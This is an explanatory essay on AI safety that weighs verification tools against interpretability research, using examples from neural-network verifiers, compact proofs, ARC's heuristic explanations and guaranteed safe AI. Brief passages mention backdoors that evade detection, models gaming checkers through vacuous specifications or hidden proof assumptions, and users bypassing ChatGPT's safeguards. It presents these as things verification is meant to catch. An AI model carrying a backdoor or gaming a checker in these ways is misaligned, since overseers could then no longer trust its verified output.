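# Verification tools and interpretability research in AI safety: what depends on what, and how to divide the work

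## What are verification tools and interpretability research, and why might their order matter?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Two of its branches address the problem that people can build AI systems whose behaviour they cannot vouch for. One builds verification tools, the software, methods and institutions that people use to check an AI system, its output or a statement by its developer. The other, interpretability research, studies how a trained model uses the numbers inside it to compute its outputs. Both branches need money and trained people, which are in limited supply.

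People can check some things without understanding them. A teacher can confirm a pupil's answer to an equation by putting the number back into it, with no idea how the pupil got there. In other cases understanding may have to come first, because someone who doesn't know how a machine works may not know what to check. Whether checking an AI model requires understanding it first depends on what the model consists of and what the check is supposed to establish.

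### Weights, activations and probes

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides an example of small neural networks. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft (its distance, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft) and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons, arranged in six layers between the input and output. A neuron is a simple calculation that combines the numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result.

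The weights are the fixed numbers that set how much each value counts in the next calculation, and each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 of them. The activations are the values the neurons take while the network processes a particular encounter, so they vary from one encounter to another.

A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs are good enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but, in almost all cases, don't understand the mechanisms it produces. An engineer could print all 13,000 weights and still have no idea why the network favours a left turn, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

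Interpretability researchers try to close that gap, and one of their simplest instruments is the probe. A probe is a small separate model that reads a concept off the activations of a large one. Suppose the concept is rain. The recipe in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which uses a language model of eight billion weights, would go like this. The researcher collects prompts that evoke rain and closely matched prompts that leave it out, runs them all through the model, and records the activations as a long list of numbers *h*. She then fits a list of probe weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

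p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the rain prompts and near 0 for the others. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Finally she tries the probe on prompts that played no part in the fitting, to see whether it has picked up the concept or merely memorised the wording. She repeats this at every layer, because a concept can be strong halfway through the network and faint by the end.

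If the probe does well, that suggests the model encodes the concept. The method relies on the hope, which *Activations as Features* (2025) states, that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Earlier researchers had found such directions for positive and negative sentiment, and for real-world space and time. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses probes as monitors, tracking how a concept strengthens and weakens as the model processes a text. A safety researcher would want to track a concept like deception in the same way.

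A probe, however, detects only a correlation. Something in the activations goes along with rain, but the model may not use it to choose its next word. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model into steps a person can follow, looks for causes. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. A probe for "carrying", a step people use when they add, would have targeted something the model didn't do.

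Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition is broad enough to include both ambitious interpretability, whose goal is a near-complete account of a model, and pragmatic interpretability, which requires only methods that measurably help with a given safety task.

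### Three things people call verification

The word "verification" causes more trouble than "interpretability", because it covers three activities with different objects.

Some researchers prove properties of a neural network itself. This is one kind of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. For a network N, it is often "for every input x in the region X, the output N(x) lies in the set Y". Guy Katz and colleagues applied this kind of verification to ACAS Xu in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper named after their verification tool. One of their specifications was that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right".

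Engineers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but because the inputs are continuous, there are always untested encounters between the tested ones. A verification tool instead searches for any input that breaks a rule, and either finds one or shows that none can exist. The tool took more than five hours to show that the "strong right" rule holds. For another rule, about what a network may advise when the two aircraft are far apart in altitude, it found a counterexample, which retraining would address, according to the paper.

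Such checks have become much faster. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition for these tools, entrants had up to 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), and one tool proved all 18 properties set for it, which concern whether small changes to an image can alter the label. The language model in the probe example has nearly sixty times as many parameters and is still small by current standards.

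A verification tool can correctly refute a property because the specification is too strict, even when the network's behaviour is acceptable. One of the 2017 specifications said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but *Reluplex* reports that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

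In its second sense, verification means proving that something an AI *produces*, most often a program, is correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that the code meets them. One task is to add two binary numbers. The specification requires that if both inputs are strings of zeros and ones, the output is also a string of zeros and ones, and its value equals the sum of the inputs' values. A proof checker, a trusted program that checks each step of a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, then accepts or rejects the result. The checker examines the program and the proof, not the weights of the model that wrote them.

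Off-the-shelf models from 2025 solved 27% of tasks in the proof language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, with five attempts per model for most tasks. With human help, models can do larger pieces of work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, developed a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler (a program that translates other programs into code that machines can run) while the authors gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result.

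The weak point is again the specification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls the step from ordinary language to a precise specification arduous. It also warns of "vacuous verification", where a model satisfies the checker with a specification so trivial that the proof is meaningless. If the specification for the addition task required only that the output be a string of zeros and ones, a program that always answered "0" would pass. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own collection that allowed trivial solutions.

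Checking a plan also requires a model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, someone could check a delivery robot's proposed route against rules about battery charge and closed corridors, but the result would depend on the accuracy of the map. Guaranteed safe AI faces the same problem at a much larger scale. In this family of proposals, a verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to check whether an AI system meets a specification.

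Finally, verification can mean checking what a developer *says*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a figure for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a company states that a training run stayed below some amount. A member of the public using the finished product can't tell whether that is true, but an auditor who is allowed to inspect the company's records of how it allocated its computers, and to interview its staff, has a decent chance of finding out.

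They distinguish verification from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, for instance by testing what it can do. The audits they propose include both and are carried out by a third party with access to non-public information. This access can range from black-box, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box, which adds the weights and activations. Audit infrastructure is the access, tools, standards, trained people and institutions that let someone other than the developer check a system.

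Unlike a proof, an audit finding rests on evidence and judgement. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. A proof about one of the ACAS Xu networks stays true as long as the weights stay the same, though it covers only what is in the specification. An auditor can also establish things that no theorem about a network could, such as whether staff followed the company's own security policy.

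No one can assess a claim like "verification is ready" or "verification is hopeless" without knowing what is being verified. Two people could make these opposite claims and both be right, if one has in mind a Dafny program with an accepted proof and the other a language model with billions of weights and no agreed specification of good behaviour.

### Prerequisites, complements and substitutes

Two lines of work can bear on each other in several ways, and three of them matter for deciding what to fund first.

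A is a *prerequisite* for B if B cannot succeed without A. In the auditing proposal, for example, an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. Two lines of work are *complements* if each has value alone but makes the other more valuable. Brundage and colleagues treat auditing as a complement to companies' internal safety practices and to regulation, and say it does not replace them. Two things are *substitutes* if each can do the other's job. The ACAS Xu table and the networks that might replace it are close to being substitutes, since an aircraft that carries one has little use for the other.

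If A is verification tools and B is interpretability, the best order depends on how the two are related. The figures below are invented and are in units of whatever a funder values. Each line of work is assumed to cost one full grant.

| If the relation is | Tools alone | Interpretability alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is a prerequisite for the tools | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Complements | 4 | 3 | 12 |
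| Substitutes | 6 | 5 | 7 |

If two grants were certain to arrive together, their order would hardly matter, because the funder would end up in the last column either way. Suppose instead that the second grant has only an even chance of arriving. In the prerequisite row, starting with interpretability has an expected value of 6 and starting with tools 5, because the tools can't be used without the science. In the complements row, starting with tools is better (8 against 7.5), but only because tools are worth slightly more alone. If interpretability were worth more alone, starting with it would be better. In the substitutes row, the funder should fund the better option first and then consider carefully where to spend the second grant, which would add only one unit here and could probably do more good on another problem.

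Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. The dependence can run in the opposite direction. For example, an outside researcher who wants to study a company's unreleased model needs a secure way to inspect its weights. Audit infrastructure of this kind is an enabling technology, meaning a tool or platform that makes other work possible. The relation can also differ between the three senses of verification, or between a modest version of a tool and a demanding one. An auditor might confirm a compute figure without knowing what the model has learned, but need to know a great deal about that to confirm that the model has no hidden aims.

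Suppose a foundation has a single grant of $10 million. It can fund a team that builds secure access for auditors, an interpretability group, or engineers who write specifications and proof tools, but only one of the three. The *opportunity cost* of its choice is the value of the best alternative. If the foundation values the three projects at 8, 6 and 5 and funds the first, the opportunity cost is 6 rather than 11, because the grant could not have paid for both of the others. Funding the project worth 6 would be a mistake even though it would do some good, because the foundation would give up the one worth 8. The same reasoning applies to people, since a researcher who spends three years on probes can't spend those years on proof checkers.

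The value of funding tools depends on what everyone else is funding. If another funder has already paid for interpretability, tools add 9 in the table's complements row, up from 4 alone, but only 2 in the substitutes row, down from 6. In the prerequisite row, their value rises from 0 to 8. This is also why timing matters. A foundation that spends its $10 million on tools this year won't have that money when the science that would make them work arrives.

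These sums are useful only once someone knows which row applies. That requires finding out whether each kind of verification tool depends on understanding what happens inside trained models, benefits from that understanding, or works without it. The answer affects how funders and researchers should divide their money, people and time between verification tools and interpretability research, and in what order.

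## Does proving something about a neural network require understanding it?

Verification tools determined whether the ACAS Xu networks obey the rules without anyone first working out how the networks choose a turn, so not every proof about a neural network requires interpretability. But the proofs that matter most for AI safety would cover much larger networks and much broader claims. Working through a small network by hand shows why those proofs are harder.

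### How verifiers bound a network's outputs

Many networks use ReLU neurons. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with two such neurons and a single input x, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose someone wants to prove that f(x) is at least 0.5 for every x in that range. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the output of each part of the network. Since x is between 0 and 1, x + 1 is between 1 and 2. ReLU doesn't change either range because neither contains negative numbers. The lower bound on the difference is then 1 − 1 = 0 and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. A lower bound of 0 isn't enough to prove that f(x) is at least 0.5.

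In fact, f(x) is always 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as if they could receive different inputs. The difference could be 0 only if x were 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

One solution is to cut the range in half. For x from 0 to 0.5, the lowest possible difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and for x from 0.5 to 1 it is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves the claim. Stronger claims require more pieces. On a piece of width w, the method gives a lower bound of 1 − w, so proving that f(x) is at least 0.99 takes 100 pieces. No finite number of pieces will prove that f(x) is at least 1, even though this is true.

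Splitting takes little computation here because there is only one input. A tool that has to halve the range of each of n inputs must check 2^n cases. That is 32 cases for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but the number of cases has 925 digits for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 input values.

The other solution is to notice that the two terms cancel. When x isn't negative, both neurons output their input unchanged, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. This takes one case and gives the exact answer. A program can find this cancellation too, even though doing so seems to require understanding the network. In linear bound propagation, the program stores a formula in x for each neuron instead of a pair of numbers, and the x's cancel when it subtracts one formula from the other.

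It becomes approximate when a neuron's input could be either positive or negative. Let x run from −1 to 1 instead. The neuron that computes ReLU(x) now outputs x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which no single straight line can describe, so the program traps it between two lines:

- ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2. It follows that f(x) is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0.
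- ReLU(x) is never less than ax, for any slope a between 0 and 1. With a = 0, this shows only that f(x) is at most 2. With a = 1, it shows that f(x) is at most 1, which is the true maximum.

A good tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. If these are still too loose, it splits the problem, for instance into a case where a neuron's input is positive and a case where it is negative. It then bounds each case and splits again only where necessary, which is called branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination, run on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, works this way.

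None of this requires anyone to know what a neuron represents. The tool exploits only shallow structure, such as which neurons are always on and which formulas cancel. How much of this structure there is depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen showed this with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose inputs could be positive or negative. On a benchmark made with Relusplitter for the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the checks and the next best tool solved 35%.

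### What verifiers have proved so far

Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition covered 553 networks and 3,618 checks. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million.

Many of the checks determine whether a small change to an input can change the network's answer. In one benchmark, a camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tool has to show that the network still recognises the object in view. Other checks determine whether a network that looks up database entries keeps its error within limits, or whether a controller keeps a simulated quadcopter stable. One benchmark requires proof that a safety property holds in every state of a system within set bounds, which is feasible because the states have only two to six dimensions.

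The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes two small vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. In 2025 the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 125 of the 200 properties set for them, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. The properties allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark and removed the easy cases beforehand, so the tool's success rate on all images would be higher. Even so, a network with almost 2,000 times as many parameters can be easier to verify if it has a simpler design and the claims about it are narrower.

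Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier of this kind that labels 83.5% of test images correctly. A verifier could guarantee the right label for 66% of the test images when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 had an accuracy of 57%, and the guaranteed share was 35%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

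The competition's language benchmark shows how far these tools are from verifying a chatbot. It concerns questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 parameters then sorts the list into one of two classes. The tools verify only the small network. To cover different wordings of a sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases and drew a 30-dimensional box around their numbers. A tool can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, but it can't show that every paraphrase falls inside the box.

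OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. Most leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models. Language models also lack a specification comparable to "the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly", and the claims that matter for safety cover every conversation a model might have, rather than a small region around one input.

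Verifiers contain bugs. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the 2025 competition with 50 properties that were false by design, with counterexamples that are hard to find. One tool reported that it had proved 12 of them, and another reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that someone else can check, so that users wouldn't have to trust the tool.

Some of the engineering now takes less work. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. A funder who wants faster verifiers of this kind doesn't have to wait for interpretability research. But the number of cases is still exponential, and knowledge of a network's mechanism might help with that.

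### Can understanding shorten a proof?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on small transformers. A compact proof is much shorter than checking every input because it uses knowledge of how the network works. The task, Max-of-K, was to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, so there were 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. That is few enough to check them all and compare each proof's result with the network's actual performance.

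The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the networks gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average. Each has a single attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each item in a sequence contributes to the output. The researchers reverse-engineered one of the networks and confirmed that the others work the same way. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The network then copies whichever number gets the most attention. Given 12, 41, 40 and 7, it gives 41 about 3.4 times as much attention as 40 and hardly any to the rest, so it outputs 41.

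The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all inputs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is that calculation, carried out on the weights of a particular network. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

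They devised 102 proof strategies. Brute force, at one extreme, runs the network on every input and requires no understanding. The "cubic" strategy, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, requires a little. It relies on the fact that the network's calculation divides into three paths, and that order hardly matters. For the earlier input 12, 41, 40, 7, the cubic proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as 12, 41, 12, 7 and 40, 41, 40, 7. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, so there are far fewer cases to check.

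The other 100 strategies are variations on a shorter, "sub-cubic" proof, which uses the rest of the mechanism. The proof relies, for example, on the fact that how much attention a number gets depends mainly on its size. The table gives results for a selection of strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
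| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified versions of two of the three paths | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The first bit of understanding shortened the proof far more than the next. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic one and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. This second saving would be greater on a larger problem, because it grows roughly in line with the number of possible values. A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments instead of 64 numbers, which would make the saving more than 10,000-fold.

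One of their tricks shows how knowledge of the mechanism tightens a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y, which is either 0 or 1. The first part is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1. The second is 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1, in both cases give or take 1 depending on something else. The sum is never below 9, but adding the lowest value of each part, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1. This is the same error as in the interval arithmetic example with x. The researchers avoid it by moving the predictable portion of the second part into the first before bounding them. The first part is then always 10, the leftover is never below −1, and the bound is 9. This helps only if most of the variation comes from y, which the researchers knew from studying the mechanism. Without the trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

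Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide understanding. They measured understanding by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour once the proof's assumptions were granted. Brute force leaves about a billion, because it assumes nothing about the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave 4,000 to 8,000. They also found that simplified descriptions that fitted a network more closely usually gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. They call the evidence for these patterns suggestive or preliminary, and it comes from one type of network doing one simple task. The researchers learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs, but they did find out which parts they didn't yet understand.

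*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later presented compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network. Researchers turn the explanation into a proof, then check how long the proof is and how much it guarantees. An inaccurate explanation gives a loose bound, and a complicated one gives a long proof. Here the verification tool helps the interpretability researcher, which is the reverse of the dependence a funder might expect. This use is valuable even if nobody ever writes a compact proof about a large model. A guarantee of 32% accuracy is worthless as a safety assurance, but if the network is actually right 99.9% of the time, researchers can tell that their explanation leaves something out.

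### The problem of structureless noise

The guarantees in the table get so much weaker partly because any explanation of a network leaves part of it unexplained. In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). The product is almost entirely a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest appears to be noise and barely affects the output.

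Multiplying the matrices out in full shows that the noise is small. A shorter proof has to skip that multiplication to save operations, so it simplifies each matrix separately and then allows for the worst way the four remainders could combine. When Gross and colleagues did this, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial.

Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 1. But a proof that uses only the size of each error can't rule out a sum as large as 100. This gap widens when the output of one layer feeds into the next, and large models have many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, more interpretability research wouldn't supply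 one.

A developer might get around this by training the network further so that the unexplained part shrinks, much as developers already train image classifiers to be easier to verify. Researchers could also settle for a claim about typical behavior instead of the worst case, as Gross and colleagues suggest.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the compact-proofs experiment, has chosen not to pursue worst-case guarantees. It considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, even if researchers come to understand the networks well. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is too strict. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour, and it is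 hard to prove that structure is absent. Mathematicians have the same trouble with π. Its digits look random, so about one in ten should be a zero, but nobody has proved this.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which is a best estimate made by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that a tenth of them are zeros. If someone later found a pattern in the digits, the estimate would change, whereas a correct proof never needs revising. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds into another curve detector, they assume no third neuron cancels its effect unless they have found one.

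ARC tried this on the Max-of-K networks. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

ARC compares explanations using surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. An explanation's total is the surprise in the explanation itself (how many details just happened to work out) plus the surprise that remains once someone accepts it. A lower total means a better explanation.

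ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it always outputs TRUE. ARC considers four explanations for this.

Without an explanation, there is one bit of uncertainty about the output for each of the 2^8 = 256 possible inputs, or 256 bits in total.

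*The last gate is an OR.* An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs. Specifying OR rather than AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75, so the total is 1 + 256 × log2(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

*The NOT gates form a pattern.* Every connection in the top half has a matching one in the bottom half. At the inputs, exactly one of each matching pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. Matching signals therefore tend to be opposites, with a correlation that starts at −1 at the inputs and halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability that the final gate outputs TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs and adds 15 bits to the 1 bit for the OR gate, so the total is 16 + 256 × log2(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

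*The AND and OR gates also form a pattern.* Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE. This leaves no surprise, and the total is 23 bits.

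In this case the best explanation is also a proof, and it would be more valuable in a larger circuit. For a circuit of the same shape with n inputs, the full explanation takes 3n − 1 bits, while brute force has to check 2^n cases. With 64 inputs, that is 191 bits against 18 billion billion cases. As at the start of the section, the choice is between splitting the inputs and noticing that two terms cancel.

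The example also shows why finding such explanations may be hard. Noting the pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits and saved barely more than that. A program that kept only big improvements would have discarded it and never reached 23. ARC plans to start with a general-purpose explanation that has many adjustable parameters, and to tune them gradually, in the same way that a network is trained. It expects to have to do this while the network itself is being trained, partly to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

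Backdoors are the main reason to doubt the approach. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase, and nobody has identified the mechanism, a heuristic explanation will leave it out and give a very low estimate of the risk. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make its estimates reliable, but a developer would still need some reason to think the search was thorough enough. A proof of average accuracy has a related weakness, because it need not identify the inputs on which the model fails. Even a guarantee of 99.99% accuracy on the Max-of-K task would allow errors on almost 1,700 inputs.

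### Extracting code from a network

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the guaranteed safe AI proposal, suggest using interpretability differently. Researchers would extract what a network has learned as ordinary program code, then verify that code rather than the network, which is full of noise.

For Max-of-K, the extracted program would be a single line that returns the largest of the four numbers, and a proof checker could confirm it immediately. The program would not be equivalent to a network that gives a wrong answer on even a few inputs, but that doesn't matter if the developer runs the program instead of the network, because nobody then has to prove anything about the network's noise. Interpretability would be needed to find the program but not to check it, so a mistaken interpretation would waste time but wouldn't make the result unsafe, as long as the specification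 was right.

Eric Michaud and colleagues tested automatic extraction on very small networks. According to Gross and colleagues, Michaud's team used techniques inspired by mechanistic interpretability to produce programs from two-dimensional recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a small memory from step to step. The Max-of-K transformers are significantly larger, but they are also toy models. The experiments show that extraction can be automated for simple algorithms, but they are far from showing that it would work on a language model.

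The proposal may have worse problems than scale. Anyone who can write a precise specification for a task can ask a language model to write a program that meets it, as Bursuc and colleagues did, without first training a special network and extracting a program from it. Extraction would be most valuable for tasks that networks can do but programmers can't write code for, such as recognising a face, and nobody knows how to write specifications for those tasks. There may also be no short program to extract. If a network has memorised a large number of facts, the best description of what it does could be a table about as large as the network, and turning the weights into code would make them no easier to check.

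### Which claims need interpretability?

Computation alone can prove a claim about a network if someone can state the claim in terms of inputs and outputs and the tool doesn't have to consider too many cases. The cases are most likely to be few enough when few inputs vary, or when they vary only slightly. It also helps if the claim leaves some slack. In the opening example, proving "at least 0.5" took two pieces and proving "at least 0.99" took 100. The claims that computation alone can prove include the ACAS Xu rules and the robustness of an image classifier to small changes. Better algorithms and faster computers will probably let tools prove more claims this way, and interpretability has little to add.

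Checking every case is impossible when a claim covers a very large range of inputs, so a proof has to exploit structure in the network. Some of this structure can come from the network's design, and verifiers find some of it automatically. The Max-of-K results suggest that knowledge of the learned mechanism can supply more. That knowledge may well be necessary for proofs about large models, but structureless noise is a reason to think it won't be sufficient. A funder who supports interpretability in the hope of such proofs is also betting that someone will solve the noise problem, or that an estimate will be enough without a proof.

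Finally, some claims are about the model's internals. "This model has no hidden aims" can't be turned into a specification until someone can say which weights or activations would amount to a hidden aim. Claims like this need interpretability before anyone can state what to prove, and a faster verifier wouldn't help.

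## Can formal verification do its work around the model instead of inside it?

Nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large language model, but a verifier can instead check each plan or program the model produces and block whatever fails. This doesn't require understanding the model, but someone has to be able to state precisely what its output must do.

### How guaranteed safe AI works

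Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that includes this one. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss the inputs that matter. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The designs have three components:

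- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls a home battery that holds 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. The world model is a single equation:

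charge in an hour = c + u − d

Here c is the current charge, u is the energy the AI proposes to buy from the grid over the next hour (negative means selling), and d is the energy the household uses, which the world model assumes is between 0 and 2 kWh. The specification is that the charge must stay between 1 and 9 kWh.

The verifier only has to check the two extremes. The charge is lowest if the household uses 2 kWh, so c + u − 2 must be at least 1, and highest if the household uses nothing, so c + u must be at most 9. When the battery holds 5 kWh, any u from −2 to 4 passes. Buying 3 kWh would leave the charge between 6 and 8, and the two sums that show this are the certificate. Buying 5 kWh could bring the charge to 10, so the verifier rejects that proposal and the battery falls back on a safe default, such as buying nothing.

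The AI may have chosen 3 because it expects electricity prices to rise, or it may have picked the number at random. The check gives the same result either way, so understanding the AI would add nothing to it. A component that blocks unverified output in this way is called a gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also covers proofs about how the AI behaves on every input, but for a large network, such proofs would bring back the problems of proving things about weights.

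The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the household uses more than 2 kWh in at most one hour out of 1,000. The chance of breaking the specification is then at most 0.1% in any hour and at most 2.4% in a day. Adding up the 8,760 hours of a year gives a bound of more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. A developer could certify the system for one day at a time and shut it down if it fails to qualify for the next. Renewing the certificate 365 times wouldn't by itself reduce the yearly risk, but it would let the developer correct the world model between renewals.

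### A program that carries its own proof

Software is easier to check than a battery because its world model can be much simpler and often has to describe only what each instruction does.

Suppose a user asks an AI for a program that compresses text by replacing each run of a letter with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes a3 b1. The user writes the specification: for every text s, decode(encode(s)) = s. The AI must supply the encoder, the decoder and a proof that they meet the specification.

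A short proof can cover every text, which no amount of testing could do. An empty text encodes to nothing and decodes to nothing, so the rule holds there. Suppose it also holds for some text s, and put a letter x in front of s. If the encoding of s begins with x, the encoder raises the count in its first pair by one. Otherwise, it adds a new pair, x1, at the front. In both cases, decoding gives x followed by s, so the rule holds for the longer text too. Repeating this step covers texts of any length.

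If the AI had written an encoder that stores each count as a single digit, the step "raises that count by one" would fail at 9, and the proof checker would reject the proof. Tests with only short runs would have missed the bug.

A checker's result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Even an AI that fails 99 times and succeeds once can be useful, because the checker rejects the 99 failures and the user loses only time and computing costs.

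The user still has to trust the checker, the specification and any assumptions the proof relies on. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that Lean's acceptance of a proof establishes correctness only relative to the stated theorem and its dependencies. An AI could "prove" anything if it could add the conclusion to the assumptions unnoticed, so the paper's system audits the assumptions separately.

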